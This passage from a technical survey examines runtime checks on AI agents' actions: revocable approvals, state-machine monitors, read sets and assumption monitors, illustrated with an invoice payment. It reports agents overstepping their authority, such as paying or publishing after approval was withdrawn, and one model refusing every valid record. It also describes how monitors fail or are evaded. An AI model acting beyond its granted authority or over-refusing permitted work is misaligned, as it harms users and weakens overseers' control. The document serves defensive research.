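The high rates without a signal are partly due to the test design. In 22 of the 36 runs per model, the agent had no way to discover the change. In the other 14, its ordinary tools would have revealed the change, but GPT completed the action without authority in 8, Sonnet in 9 and Gemma in 13.

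The notice greatly reduced failures. Most of Qwen's remaining failures happened because it sent the write together with the preparation step, before a notice could arrive. The status tool helped only agents that used it, and GPT checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but Sonnet in only 12. A company should therefore send agents a notice instead of relying on them to ask. The manager can still withdraw approval after the agent last checks, so the sink also has to check the approval.

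Another test gave the models records that the system had marked as invalid and required them to commit or abort. Qwen committed 207 of 215 such records. GPT committed only four, but it also refused all 54 valid records. Its stated reason was that they needed another check, which the test didn't allow. A model's caution is therefore a poor substitute for a check that distinguishes valid from invalid records.

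### Unauthorised changes that count as success

Ordinary measures of task success can miss these failures. Santos-Grueiro took three customer service tasks from τ-bench and added an approval that the customer could revoke. When the customer revoked it just before the first change to the database, Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet still made the change in all 12 unprotected runs. The benchmark's official scorer gave all 12 runs full credit, because it compares only the final database with the expected one. When the agent saw a notice of the revocation, it never made the change.

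Three tasks are too few to establish a general rate, but *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found a similar problem on a larger benchmark, where agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of tasks. Only 1.5% of runs did so without completing the task, so measuring only completion would count most of the violations as successes. GLM 5.3 completed almost every task but also had the highest rates of completing tasks by exceeding its authority, up to 24.8%. Developers who choose a model by its completion rate could pick one that exceeds its authority more often.

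### What agents do after a refusal

A refusal at the sink prevents the unauthorised action, but the agent may then look for another way to finish the task. Santos-Grueiro studied this with OpenHands agents that fixed two old bugs in the Python library Requests and then published the result. Approval to publish to production disappeared without notice after the agent had read it. The agent had instructions to publish to a staging copy, which had its own approval, if this happened.

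With no check on the grant, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 runs. The code passed its tests every time, so the tests did not reveal the problem. With CommitGate, none of the 12 runs reached production; the agent published to staging instead in 11 and stopped in one. CommitGate also allowed publication in all 12 runs in which the approval stayed valid. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, even when nothing changed, so their runs provide little evidence of how they handle a refusal.

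These agents' instructions pointed to a permitted alternative. In the 1,440-run study, 42 protected runs per model left a legitimate way to continue, such as waiting for a review to finish. GPT found such a way in 30 of the 42 runs, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. Anthropic's interface refused Fable's other 13 runs, so Fable succeeded in every run that the interface answered. For the Harlow payment, the refusal message should state what the agent may do next, such as asking the manager for a new approval.

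### What the proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean that every effect has a valid justification when the sink applies it. The proofs depend on several assumptions, and Santos-Grueiro gives counterexamples for the first four in the table.

| Assumption | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Every protected effect passes through the sink | A write by another route takes effect with no valid justification |
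| The sink checks and acts in one indivisible step | The sink can apply a change after its approval has gone |
| The policy includes every fact that matters | The sink can apply a forbidden change that passes all its checks |
| Those who sign claims are honest and never reuse an identifier | Claims from two approvals can pass as one |
| Clocks stay within *ε* of the correct time | A reservation can last longer than *τ* + 2*ε* |

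The proofs cover a model of the system, not the Python services, and they leave out crashes and policy changes. The two prototypes with separate services don't meet the assumption about honest claims. In one, for example, the claim about the ticket's version comes from what the agent observed, not from the approval. The proof that every accepted justification contains an approval given for the current version therefore doesn't apply to either prototype.

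### Facts missing from the policy

The assumption about the policy is the hardest to satisfy, because somebody has to think of every fact that could make the action wrong. Shu built a similar system, BSC-R, described in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026). It ties each authorisation to the exact action and a chosen set of facts, then checks them again at the sink.

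Shu changed the facts or the action after an initial check, which made 4,403 actions invalid. A system with only the initial check let all of them through. Rechecking only the action at the sink let through 61%, and rechecking only the facts let through 39%. Rechecking both stopped every invalid action and allowed all 5,899 valid ones. BSC-R was built to detect these kinds of changes, so the result mainly shows that the check has to cover both the action and the facts.

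BSC-R did worse on 2,560 attacks from a test suite that other researchers had written for their own system, *CONTINUITY* (2026). BSC-R let through 25% of them, because the suite tests facts that it doesn't record, such as where a piece of data came from. Shu's reimplementation of Santos-Grueiro's approach let through 44.5%, though Santos-Grueiro responds that the reimplementation used a different policy and sink. The researchers' own system let through none, as expected on a suite designed around it.

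When Santos-Grueiro ran that system's unmodified code, it applied a permit for version 7 of a ticket after the ticket had moved to version 8. But it refused unexpired permits whose approval had been revoked, whereas CommitGate's reservations remain usable until they expire.

Tying an approval to too many facts can make the system refuse valid actions. When Santos-Grueiro tied approvals to a counter that rose whenever anything in the service changed, the system refused all nine harmless actions in the test. It allowed all nine when the approvals depended only on facts relevant to each action. Shu's first design refused valid actions because another program had replaced an authorisation record with an equivalent one that had a new identifier.

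A change to the supplier's bank account should block the Harlow payment, but a change to its phone number shouldn't. The policy also needs to require that the invoice is still unpaid. Without that condition, if a colleague has already settled the invoice by cheque, the sink pays Harlow a second time, because the manager's approval is still valid and the request matches it exactly.

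## Monitors built as state machines

A payment request doesn't show whether the invoice is still unpaid, because that depends on what happened earlier. The monitor has to remember it. Several rules for the purchasing agent need memory of this kind:

- The agent may pay Harlow only after the manager approves the payment.
- The agent may not send anything outside the company after it has read confidential files.
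- Each approval covers one payment.

Under these rules, the same call can be acceptable at one point in a run and forbidden at another. A fixed list of permitted calls can't express this, but a state machine can, because it keeps a short record, called its state, and updates it after each event. Agenra's quota, a counter that falls with every call, is a simple example.

### A security automaton for the payment

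A security automaton is a state machine that reads a program's actions one by one and stops the program before an action that would break the policy. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, defined it by four parts:

- *Q*, a set of states
- *Q*₀ ⊆ *Q*, the states in which it can start
- *I*, the set of events it can read
- *δ*: *Q* × *I* → 2^*Q*, a function that gives the possible next states for each state and event

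The automaton keeps a set *Q*′ of states it might be in, starting with *Q*₀. When it reads an event *s*, it replaces *Q*′ with the union of *δ*(*q*, *s*) over every *q* in *Q*′. If *Q*′ becomes empty, the event violates the policy, and the monitor stops the program. In Schneider's example, a program may not send messages after it reads a file. The automaton has a "no file read" state and a "file read" state, and the second has no transition for a send.

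The table shows an automaton for the Harlow payment. "Pay" means the exact request that the manager approved, because other checks handle changes to the account or amount.

| Current state | Manager approves | Manager withdraws approval | Agent asks to pay | Agent makes any other call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Approved | Waiting | Halted, payment blocked | Waiting |
| Approved | Approved | Waiting | Used, payment allowed | Approved |
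| Used | Used | Used | Halted, payment blocked | Used |
| Halted | Halted | Halted | Halted, payment blocked | Halted, call blocked |

Each invoice has its own copy of the automaton, so next month's payment to Harlow starts in Waiting. Suppose the agent reads the invoice, the manager approves it, and the agent pays. The automaton accepts this run:

Waiting → (read) Waiting → (approve) Approved → (pay) Used

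If the agent then asks to pay again, the automaton rejects the run at the fourth event and the second $500 stays in the account:

Waiting → (read) Waiting → (approve) Approved → (pay) Used → (pay) Halted

No action by the agent can move the automaton out of the Halted state. A new approval can't either, because the manager might give one without knowing that something went wrong. An administrator has to start a new automaton through a channel that the agent can't reach. The monitor must also store the state outside the agent's process, or the agent could clear the halt by restarting.

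A repeated payment request may only be a retry after a lost reply, so halting is a harsh response. The automaton could instead refuse the second payment and stay in Used. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) provides for both responses. Its contracts for robots include guards, which are conditions that must hold before a particular action, and abort conditions, which halt everything at once. For payments, a company could reserve halting for signs that the monitor has lost control, such as a transfer that never passed through it.

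### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

Schneider proved that a monitor of this type can enforce only safety properties, rules that forbid something bad from happening. Let *P* be the set of permitted runs, *σ* a run, and *σ*[..*i*] its first *i* steps. *P* is a safety property if, for every *σ* ∉ *P*,

∃*i* such that ∀*τ*, *σ*[..*i*]*τ* ∉ *P*.

Every forbidden run reaches a step after which no continuation *τ* can make the run allowed. Paying Harlow without approval is such a step, so the monitor can stop the agent just before the payment.

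No single step breaks the rule "Harlow is eventually paid", because however long the agent delays, it could still pay tomorrow. Rules that something good must eventually happen are called liveness properties. Stopping the agent can't enforce them, since that would only ensure that Harlow never gets paid.

Adding a deadline makes the promise a safety property, because any violation then happens at an identifiable moment. But a monitor still can't enforce it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) explains why by separating events a monitor can prevent from events it can only observe. The paper compares a rule that bans logins for three units of time after a failure with a rule that requires a delivery within three units of a request. The monitor can enforce the first rule by refusing logins, but it can't enforce the second because it can't stop time from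 passing. For the same reason, a monitor can enforce "no payment for 24 hours after an account number changes" but not "every approved invoice is paid within 30 days".

The company bans sending anything after reading confidential files because it wants no secret to reach an outsider. Schneider points out that a single run can't establish that no secret has leaked, because whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different. The ban is a stricter rule that a monitor can check, but it also blocks harmless messages. A monitor that blocks everything satisfies every safety property. Basin and colleagues therefore ask for both soundness, which means stopping every run that breaks the policy, and transparency, which means not stopping any run that obeys it.

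An edit automaton can stop the program, suppress an action and let the program continue, or insert an action that the program didn't request. This lets it enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Suppose the company requires every payment to have an entry in its accounts by the end of the run. If the monitor releases the payment first, the agent might exit before making the entry. An edit automaton can suppress the payment, wait until the agent submits the entry, and then release the entry and insert the payment. This works only if the agent can write the entry without the provider's receipt and the automaton acts before the commit point.

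### Checking rules over a whole run

While an agent is still working, a monitor can check only the part of the run that has happened so far. Runtime verification, the field concerned with checking running programs against formal rules, therefore uses three verdicts. "Satisfied" means every possible continuation obeys the rule, "violated" means none does, and "inconclusive" means the outcome depends on what happens next.

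| Rule | Before any payment | After one payment | After two payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harlow must be paid at some point | Inconclusive | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Harlow must not be paid twice | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Violated |

Before an irreversible call runs, the monitor has to compute the verdict it would reach if the call went ahead, and block the call if that verdict is "violated".

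*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks rules of this kind for agents that use skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for particular jobs. A skill's documentation often contains rules, such as "validate a file before using it", but the software that runs the agent usually doesn't enforce them. VIGIL turns each tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, an outcome and an output. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 translates the documentation into formal rules. Z3, a program that tests whether logical statements can all be true together, checks the events against those rules.

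The rule language has six standard forms: a prohibition, a precondition, a required response, a response within a set number of events, a problem that must be resolved by the end, and a ban that lasts until something else happens. As a precondition, the approval rule for Harlow would be

pay(*e*) ⇒ ∃*e*′ before *e* such that approve(*e*′) and account(*e*′) = account(*e*).

If the manager approved account A but the agent asks to pay account B, the recorded events contradict this formula. Z3 then finds the conflicting conditions, which VIGIL uses to identify the offending call.

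VIGIL checks prohibitions and preconditions before each call, but it checks for unfinished obligations only when the run ends. If the agent pays Harlow and never enters the payment in the accounts, VIGIL can report the missing entry only after the money has gone.

The precondition above would also let one approval justify any number of payments, because checking for an approval doesn't use it up. VIGIL's "until" form could forbid another payment until a new approval arrives. But if the manager approved two payments in advance, that rule would wrongly block the second, so the monitor needs to count approvals and payments.

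### Approvals that a payment uses up

Petri nets are state machines that can count. A Petri net has places, which hold marks, and transitions, which remove marks from some places and add them to others. A transition can happen only if the marks it needs are present. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, use marks for approvals. For Harlow, the manager's approval would add a mark to a place called "approved", and a payment would remove one. Let *M* be the number of marks there now, *M*₀ the number at the start, and *y* the number of times each event has happened. Then

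*M* = *M*₀ + *y*(approve) − *y*(pay) ≥ 0.

If the place starts empty, payments can never outnumber approvals. This holds for any number of approvals, whereas a security automaton with finitely many states needs a limit, fixed in advance, on how many approvals can be waiting.

In a coloured Petri net, each mark also carries data. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) uses such a net to record the stage of the task, the agent's capabilities and the evidence it has collected. Before the agent starts, a separate language model turns the user's request into capabilities. This model receives only the request and reviewed tool definitions, so a malicious web page can't influence it. For the Harlow payment, the capability mark would list the payment tool, Harlow's account, the amount of $500 and a limit of one use.

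ToolFence allows a call when

StageOK ∧ ToolEffectOK ∧ BindOK ∧ *κ* > 0,

which means that the task has reached the right stage, the tool and its effect match the capability, the arguments have permitted values or sources, and at least one use remains. The output of a tool can supply evidence but can't create a capability. A forged invoice therefore can't authorise a payment to the forger's account.

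Like CapLease, ToolFence reserves a use before the payment, commits it when a receipt arrives and keeps it reserved if the outcome is unknown. It returns the use if there is proof that the payment didn't happen.

The first model may not foresee every step a task needs. When the agent asks for a capability that isn't in the net, another isolated model can approve it and add it. Fixed code checks each call, but what the agent may do still depends on two language models' judgement.

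### Blocking as little as safety allows

Some events are beyond the monitor's control. A bank may report fraud, a manager may refuse a request, or a tool may fail. Gu and Zhu calculate in advance which of the agent's actions are safe whatever such events follow. The calculation starts with every state the system can reach and removes:

1. every forbidden state
2. every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state
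3. every state from which the agent can no longer finish, hand over or properly abandon the task

It repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Let *K* be the set of states that remain, and let *M*ₜ be the state that follows action *t*. The supervisor (the part of the monitor that applies this result) allows *t* exactly when *M*ₜ ∈ *K*. Gu and Zhu show that this supervisor is safe and always leaves a way to finish, and that no other supervisor with both properties allows an action that this one refuses.

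The main example is an agent that releases software. An incident can freeze all releases at any time, and nothing may go live during a freeze. In the first design, a release that has started finishes by itself. An incident could always occur before it finishes, so the only safe supervisor is one that never lets the agent release anything. Adding a separate "publish" step solves this, because the supervisor can refuse that step during a freeze.

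A rule that no money may reach Harlow after a fraud alert would cause the same problem. If the provider completes every submitted payment, an alert could arrive after submission but before the money reaches Harlow, so the supervisor would have to refuse every payment to enforce the rule. To avoid this, the company would need either a provider that releases the money in a second step or a weaker rule that forbids only new submissions after an alert.

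The least restrictive supervisor, which refuses only what safety requires, can issue more refusals than a stricter one. Suppose an agent can finish a task directly or take a detour that is safe in itself. On the detour, it asks for a forbidden action 99% of the time, and each refusal requires another call to the model. If the agent chooses the detour half the time, the task takes 51 calls on average under the least restrictive supervisor, but only two under one that refuses the detour. The saving depends on predicting the agent's behaviour. If the agent nearly always tries the detour but rarely asks for the forbidden action there, the task can take 100 calls under the stricter supervisor instead of two. Neither supervisor ever allows the forbidden action, so a wrong prediction wastes calls but doesn't make the system unsafe.

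### When the monitor is unsure of the facts

A monitor may have to rely on a classifier that estimates whether a file is confidential. Turning each estimate into a yes or no loses information, so the monitor can miss several small risks that add up to a large one.

In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) keep the probabilities. When the agent proposes call *t* in state *s*, their monitor first computes the next state, *s*′ = *Δ*(*s*, *t*). If the risk in *s*′ is too high, the monitor blocks the call, discards *s*′ and tells the agent. Otherwise the tool runs, and *s*′ becomes the current state.

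In their example, an agent redacts file A, combines the result with file B and sends it to a supplier. File A is confidential with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, the chance of a leak is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.272.

But redaction might fail on the kind of secret that A contains, and only when B is harmless. The worst-case risk is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A company that blocks any call with a risk of 30% or more would stop the email under the second calculation but not the first.

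Finding the exact worst case can involve 2^*n* combinations for *n* facts, which is too slow for long runs. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster calculation that considers facts in pairs, and prove that its result is never below the true worst case. But the result can be too high. On long runs that combine many files, it can rise to 1 even if each file carries little risk, and the monitor would then block every attempt to share anything. The proof assumes that an attacker can't make the classifier or redaction tool fail more often than in testing.

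### How the four designs performed

The researchers measured different things, so the table can't rank the designs.

| Design | Test | Unsafe behaviour | Cost to legitimate work | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 152 recorded runs of agents using skills | Detected 69 of 72 violations | Flagged 8 of 80 harmless runs; no figures for task success | 4.38 seconds per run |
| ToolFence | Four attack benchmarks, with Qwen3-max | Attack success fell from 21.2% to 0% on AgentDojo and from 76.3% to 29.4% on AgentLAB | Completion of unattacked tasks fell by 1.3 to 4.3 percentage points | 10.3 seconds per task instead of 6.3 |
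| Gu and Zhu's supervisor | 10,000 scripted runs per setting | No unauthorised releases | All tasks completed, with about 1.5 refusals of premature requests per run | No figures |
| Solko-Breslin and colleagues' verifier | 574 recorded runs from Intercode and ATBench, before exclusions | Blocked every action above the risk limit | At most 1.7% of blocks were unnecessary; no figures for task success | 0.22 to 0.30 seconds on average |

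VIGIL's results are the best evidence that memory helps. AgentSpec and Progent, which judge each call as the agent proposes it, detected only 34 and 40 of the same 72 violations. Claude Opus 4.6, judging the whole run, detected 48. On AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL performed nearly the same as the model judge. A company whose rules concern only individual calls would therefore gain little from VIGIL.

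Most of VIGIL's delay comes from translating the documentation, which takes about four seconds, but a company could do this once for each skill. The check takes 0.27 seconds. Translation also causes errors. In one case, the model turned a rule about bulk calendar changes into a rule about any calendar change, so VIGIL flagged a harmless edit. VIGIL also missed a script that created an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file, because both steps happened inside one tool call.

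The researchers also ran VIGIL on 216 runs of published skills, with stand-ins for the real external commands. It raised 44 alerts, and they confirmed 34 of them. In one, Databricks' instructions told the agent to stop unless its command-line program was recent enough. The version check failed, but the agent continued.

ToolFence had the lowest or joint-lowest attack success rate in all 15 combinations of benchmark and model that Li, Cao and Xiao tested. Agents protected by it also completed more tasks under attack on AgentDojo, 62.1% compared with 55.2%. In a separate test of how much the monitor's memory contributes, a version that checked only the tool and the source of its arguments admitted 84.5% of unauthorised calls in an AgentDojo set. Checking the stage of the task reduced this to 45.2%, and counting uses reduced it to 6.0%. The test confirms that a check without memory misses calls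 made at the wrong stage or with no uses left, but the size of each fall reflects how many such calls the researchers added to the set.

The 29.4% on AgentLAB is far too high for irreversible payments. These attacks spread malicious instructions over several records so that the harmful action looks like a normal part of the job. The reviewing model can then grant too broad a capability, which the net correctly enforces.

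Gu and Zhu used a script in place of a language model, so their results show how the monitor handles bad requests but not how an agent reacts to refusals. Their comparison with a content filter is still useful. Even with no attack, the script asked to release software too early in about 15% of runs. The filter let these requests through because they contained nothing malicious, while the net refused them because there was no approval to use.

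The near-perfect figures for the probabilistic verifier measure only how closely its fast calculation matches the exact one. Solko-Breslin and colleagues counted an action as a violation if its exact worst-case risk was above the limit, whether or not anything leaked. They also generated the probabilities at random and left out runs with more than 12 facts and rules in total. A simulation that assumed independence caught only 60% to 70% of the violations on Intercode, which is good evidence against making that assumption.

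### Keeping the monitor's state true

A proof about a state machine protects the company only if the machine's state matches the world. Gu and Zhu state the assumptions under which their proof applies to a running system, and describe how the system can become unsafe if any one of them fails.

| Assumption | Example of failure |
|---|---|
| The starting state is correct | The net starts with an approval that nobody gave |
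| Each real step matches the step in the net | The software treats a call that deletes the production database as one that deletes the test copy |
| The forbidden states include every unsafe situation | Nobody listed a leaked credential as forbidden |
| Every consequential action passes through the monitor | The agent calls the release service from a command line |
| The monitor learns of every relevant outside event | An incident freezes releases, but nobody tells the monitor |

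Gu and Zhu consider the second the most error-prone in practice, because software has to translate the model's text into a step in the net. The last is hard because a company can't guarantee that events in the outside world will be reported, even if it can confine an agent and withhold its credentials.

The monitor must therefore accept uncontrollable events whenever they occur. In the Harlow automaton, the manager can withdraw approval in any state, so every row of the table has an entry for that event. If Gu and Zhu's monitor observes an event that the net doesn't allow for, it stops admitting actions and calls a person, since its state may be wrong. This safeguard can't detect an event that nobody reports, and it can miss a late report because the net may still allow for the event when the report arrives.

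The monitor also has to process events one at a time, and no outside event may come between an action and the matching change of state. For a payment through an outside provider, CommitGate's reservations narrow the gap between the payment and the state change.

The colleague's cheque to Harlow is an outside event that the Harlow automaton leaves out. The table needs another column for the event "invoice settled elsewhere", which moves the automaton from Waiting or Approved to Used. The accounts system must report the cheque before the agent asks to pay.

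## Turning the assumptions behind an evaluation into checks

The manager was right to approve the Harlow payment, but the colleague's cheque makes that approval out of date. Test results for an agent can go out of date too. Suppose the company tested the purchasing agent on several hundred invoices, some of them forged, and concluded that it could make approved payments unattended. If the model's developer later replaces the model, those results are for an agent the company no longer runs.

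An outdated evaluation is riskier than an outdated judgement about one invoice because it endangers every payment the agent makes from then on, not just one. The remedy is similar. The company records what the evaluation relied on, watches for changes, and stops irreversible actions when any of those assumptions no longer holds.

### When a case changes after the decision

An approval can be valid when somebody gives it and invalid by the time an agent acts on it. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, call this the evaluation-execution gap. Their main example is an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one at $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200. In their design, a controller handles the change in five steps:

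1. The controller keeps every event in the case in an ordered log that nobody can edit. It works out the current state of the case from this log, without calling a model or looking anything up elsewhere.
2. When the agent proposes to pay $4,800, the controller checks the facts, the policy, the agent's authority and the required evidence, and allows the payment. It also stores a read set, the recorded list of facts and rules, with their values and versions, that the decision used. The $4,800 estimate and the $5,000 limit are both in it.
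3. The $7,200 estimate enters the log. The read set includes the loss estimate, so the controller marks the decision as stale.
4. The controller decides again. The new amount needs senior review, so the system holds the payment and sends the claim to a reviewer.
5. Immediately before any payment, the software that holds the credentials checks with the controller that the permission is still current.

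Other events, such as a change to the claimant's phone number, leave the decision in force. In symbols, suppose the controller made decision *d* at position *n* in the log, and let *R*(*d*) be its read set. At a later position *m*, the decision is current only if

changed(*eᵢ*) ∩ *R*(*d*) = ∅ for every event *eᵢ* with *n* < *i* ≤ *m*,

where changed(*eᵢ*) is the set of facts and rules that event *eᵢ* changed.

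This is why restoring the old value does not revive the approval. Suppose an adjuster withdraws the $7,200 estimate and the figure returns to $4,800. The amount matches the read set again, but the log now contains two events that changed it, so the old decision stays stale and the controller has to make a new one. This is sensible because whoever approved the first $4,800 didn't know that anyone would dispute it, and the second $4,800 may rest on different evidence. If everything is in order, the new decision can allow the payment at once.

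Read sets also work for approvals by people. In another example from Bhadane and colleagues, an agent reviews an application to insure a commercial property. The file lists three exceptions to the insurer's guidelines, which the agent summarises as "one material issue". A senior underwriter reads all three and approves the application, and then an inspector reports a fourth. The read set lists the exceptions separately, so the new one makes the approval stale. The log keeps facts separate from agents' assertions about them, because if the system had kept only the agent's summary, it would have had nothing to compare the fourth exception with.

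A read set for the Harlow payment might look like this:

| Entry | Value when the manager approved | Event that makes the approval stale |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice | Version 1, for $500 | Harlow sends a corrected invoice |
| Status of the invoice | Unpaid | The colleague settles it by cheque |
| Harlow's account number | The one in the supplier directory | Somebody edits the directory entry |
| Manager's authority | May approve up to $1,000 | The company lowers the limit |
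| Payment policy | Version 12 | The company adopts version 13 |

Bhadane and colleagues argue that every irreversible action in their system is backed by a current decision when the request is sent. They assume that every such action goes through the controller, that every relevant event reaches the log in time, that nobody alters the log or the old versions of the policy, and that no event can come between the final check and the request. The second payment goes through without breaking the guarantee if the colleague forgets to record the cheque, or if nobody put the invoice's status in the read set.

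### The 42-case replay

To illustrate the design, Bhadane and colleagues ran it on 42 cases. They wrote each case themselves as a script of events, with no live agent. The comparison system made each decision once and never rechecked it.

| Measure | Decides once | Uses read sets |
|---|---|---|
| Later-invalidated approvals that the system identified | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Actions that took effect although the final state of the case ruled them out | 15 of 23 | 1 of 23 |
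| Proposals sent to a person | 5 of 43 | 14 of 43 |
| Sound cases held unnecessarily | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The one bad action under the read-set design had already left the controller when the case changed, so it needed compensation afterwards.

These figures are weak evidence that the design is better than its alternatives. The comparison system could not detect changes, so it was bound to score zero. The paper acknowledges that a system that simply rechecked its policy before acting could catch many of the same changes. Two of the four authors use email addresses at runctrl.ai, which suggests a commercial interest in this kind of product. The nearly threefold increase in requests to people could also worsen approval fatigue.

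In five further cases, between 10 and 20 irrelevant events followed each permission. A version that treated every change to the case as relevant made 74 repeat decisions and needlessly withdrew permission five times, while the version with read sets did neither. But the researchers had listed the relevant facts by hand, so the test doesn't show that a company could identify them all in a real workflow.

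### A token that carries a hash of its read set

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes a different way to detect changes. Its system estimates the possible loss from each proposed action and reserves that amount from a risk budget. It then issues a signed token containing a hash of the read set. Before the action runs, the executor compares this hash with one for the current facts. If they differ, the token is invalid, and the system either assesses the action again or falls back on a safe default. For a payment above a set limit, the default is a draft that a person must approve.

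A log detects only the events that somebody reports, but a hash detects any change in the facts that the executor rereads, provided the read set includes version numbers that only increase. Without them, the hash would match again if the estimate went from $4,800 to $7,200 and back. A company can use both, because a fresh hash comparison at the commit point reveals a change only when the agent tries to act, whereas a log can alert a reviewer days earlier.

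### What a test before release takes for granted

The conclusion that the purchasing agent can work unattended has a read set too, but it is harder to write, because testers may not notice what they are relying on. These are typical assumptions, with a signal that could reveal the failure of each:

| Assumption | How it can fail | Possible signal |
|---|---|---|
| The model and prompt are the versions tested | The developer changes the model but keeps its name | The provider's version identifier and a hash of the prompt |
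| The tools have the schemas tested | A server's owner adds an argument | A hash of each schema |
| The agent has only the permissions tested | An administrator widens a token | A comparison of current permissions with the tested list |
| Test and production systems are separate | A test credential also works in production | A harmless request with that credential, which should fail |
| Agents cannot communicate with one another | Two agents can write to the same folder | A test message, which should not arrive |
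| The monitor works | An update disables one of its rules | A forbidden test request, which it should refuse |

All of these failures are plausible. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications depend on models that another company maintains and may change without notice. The PocketOS agent reached production while working in staging. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported that supposedly isolated agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had been communicating with one another.

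When an assumption fails, the test results don't become false. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, therefore separates the validity of evidence from its applicability. A piece of evidence *e* can support an agent's authority at time *t* only if

Valid(*e*, *t*) ∧ Applicable(*e*, *Xₜ*),

where *Xₜ* is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. Suppose a company tests a trading agent in calm markets and lets it trade alone. If the market then collapses, the test report is still authentic and accurate, but it no longer describes the conditions the agent faces. The company can reduce the agent's authority without having to show that anything is wrong with the agent.

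To turn an evaluation's assumptions into checks, people need to know which conclusions depend on which assumptions. An assumption register records this. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) proposes attaching each assumption to the claims and evidence that depend on it, and making a named person or role responsible for it. If the isolation between agents fails, the company can look up which test results relied on it. Results from a test of how well the agent reads invoices may still apply, but results from a test of whether it resists instructions from other programs may not.

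Comparing versions is enough to check some assumptions. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a certificate tied to the agent's code, the model version and the version of the business rules that the tests came from. The certificate becomes invalid if any of the three changes, and it also expires after a set time. But if an administrator gives two agents access to the same folder, none of the three changes and the certificate stays valid, so the assumption that agents do not share folders needs its own monitor.

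### Making one assumption into a monitor

An assumption monitor is a runtime check that reports when a condition relied on in an evaluation no longer holds or can no longer be confirmed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots, lists what each monitored condition should specify, and the list also suits software agents. Here it is for the isolation of the purchasing agent, with invented values:

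| Item | Choice for this monitor |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The purchasing agent cannot exchange messages with any other agent |
| Signal | A test program, with the same network and file access as the agent, tries to leave a message for another agent |
| Update rate | Every minute |
| Threshold | One delivered message means failure, and three minutes without a result means the state is unknown |
| Response | Stop payments but let the agent continue reading invoices |
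| Deadline | Before the broker releases another payment |
| Owner | The head of infrastructure security |

The signal can't come from the agent's own account of its behaviour. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that monitoring for drift run independently of the agent. Even an independent signal covers only the routes that the test program tries. If agents can also communicate through comments in a shared code repository, every test could still pass.

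### Four states and what moves between them

The monitor needs more than "pass" and "fail", because the signal can also stop arriving. It can use four states:

- **Holds:** the latest signal is recent and shows no problem.
- **Unknown:** the signal is late, missing or unreadable.
- **Failed:** a signal has shown that the assumption is false.
- **Re-established:** the owner has dealt with the problem, but nobody has restored the agent's authority yet.

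Only "holds" permits irreversible actions. The monitor starts in "unknown", so one that nobody has connected properly can't permit a payment.

| Current state | Signal passes | Signal is late or unreadable | Signal shows a breach | Owner signs off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | Unknown | Failed | Holds |
| Unknown | Holds if other records cover the gap, otherwise Unknown | Unknown | Failed | Re-established |
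| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Re-established |
| Re-established | Re-established | Failed | Failed | Holds |

If a signal is late, the monitor switches to "unknown" even if the last result was good, because a test at 10:00 cannot detect a connection opened at 10:05. When results resume, the monitor can return to "holds" by itself only if something else, such as a complete network log, accounts for the missing period. Otherwise the owner has to investigate.

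A passing signal doesn't end the "failed" state, much as a restored value doesn't revive an old approval. The agents may have exchanged instructions while connected, and closing the connection doesn't remove them from the agents' memory. The owner must therefore find the cause, clear anything the agents stored and have the affected tests repeated before signing off. A second sign-off then restores the agent's authority. This follows the rule in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* that a robot should resume work only after someone has resolved the problem and renewed its authority. If a signal is late during "re-established", the monitor returns to "failed", because a short outage could otherwise let it skip the last sign-off.

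Other designs treat missing information less strictly. The monitor proposed by Tuan and Sanyal intervenes when a rule is violated, but only increments a counter when the result is inconclusive. That suits a rule whose outcome depends on later events, such as a requirement to file a report when the agent still has time to do so, but it would be unsafe for an isolation check that has stopped returning results.

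### Connecting the monitor to a lease

The broker could look up the state of every assumption before each payment. A simpler method is to limit the lease that lets the agent make payments, so that it ends when the supporting signals become too old. Let *tᵢ* be the time of the latest passing signal for assumption *i*, and *Fᵢ* the greatest age the company accepts for it. The lease should end no later than

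min*ᵢ* (*tᵢ* + *Fᵢ*).

Suppose the isolation test passed at 10:00:00 and its result is valid for three minutes. The model version check passed at 9:50:00 and is valid for an hour. At 10:00:30, the agent requests a 15-minute lease. The isolation result expires first, so the lease ends at 10:03:00. The agent can pay Harlow at 10:02, but to pay at 10:04 it needs a new lease, which it can get only if another isolation test has passed. If the monitor crashes, payments stop at 10:03 even if no one sends a warning.

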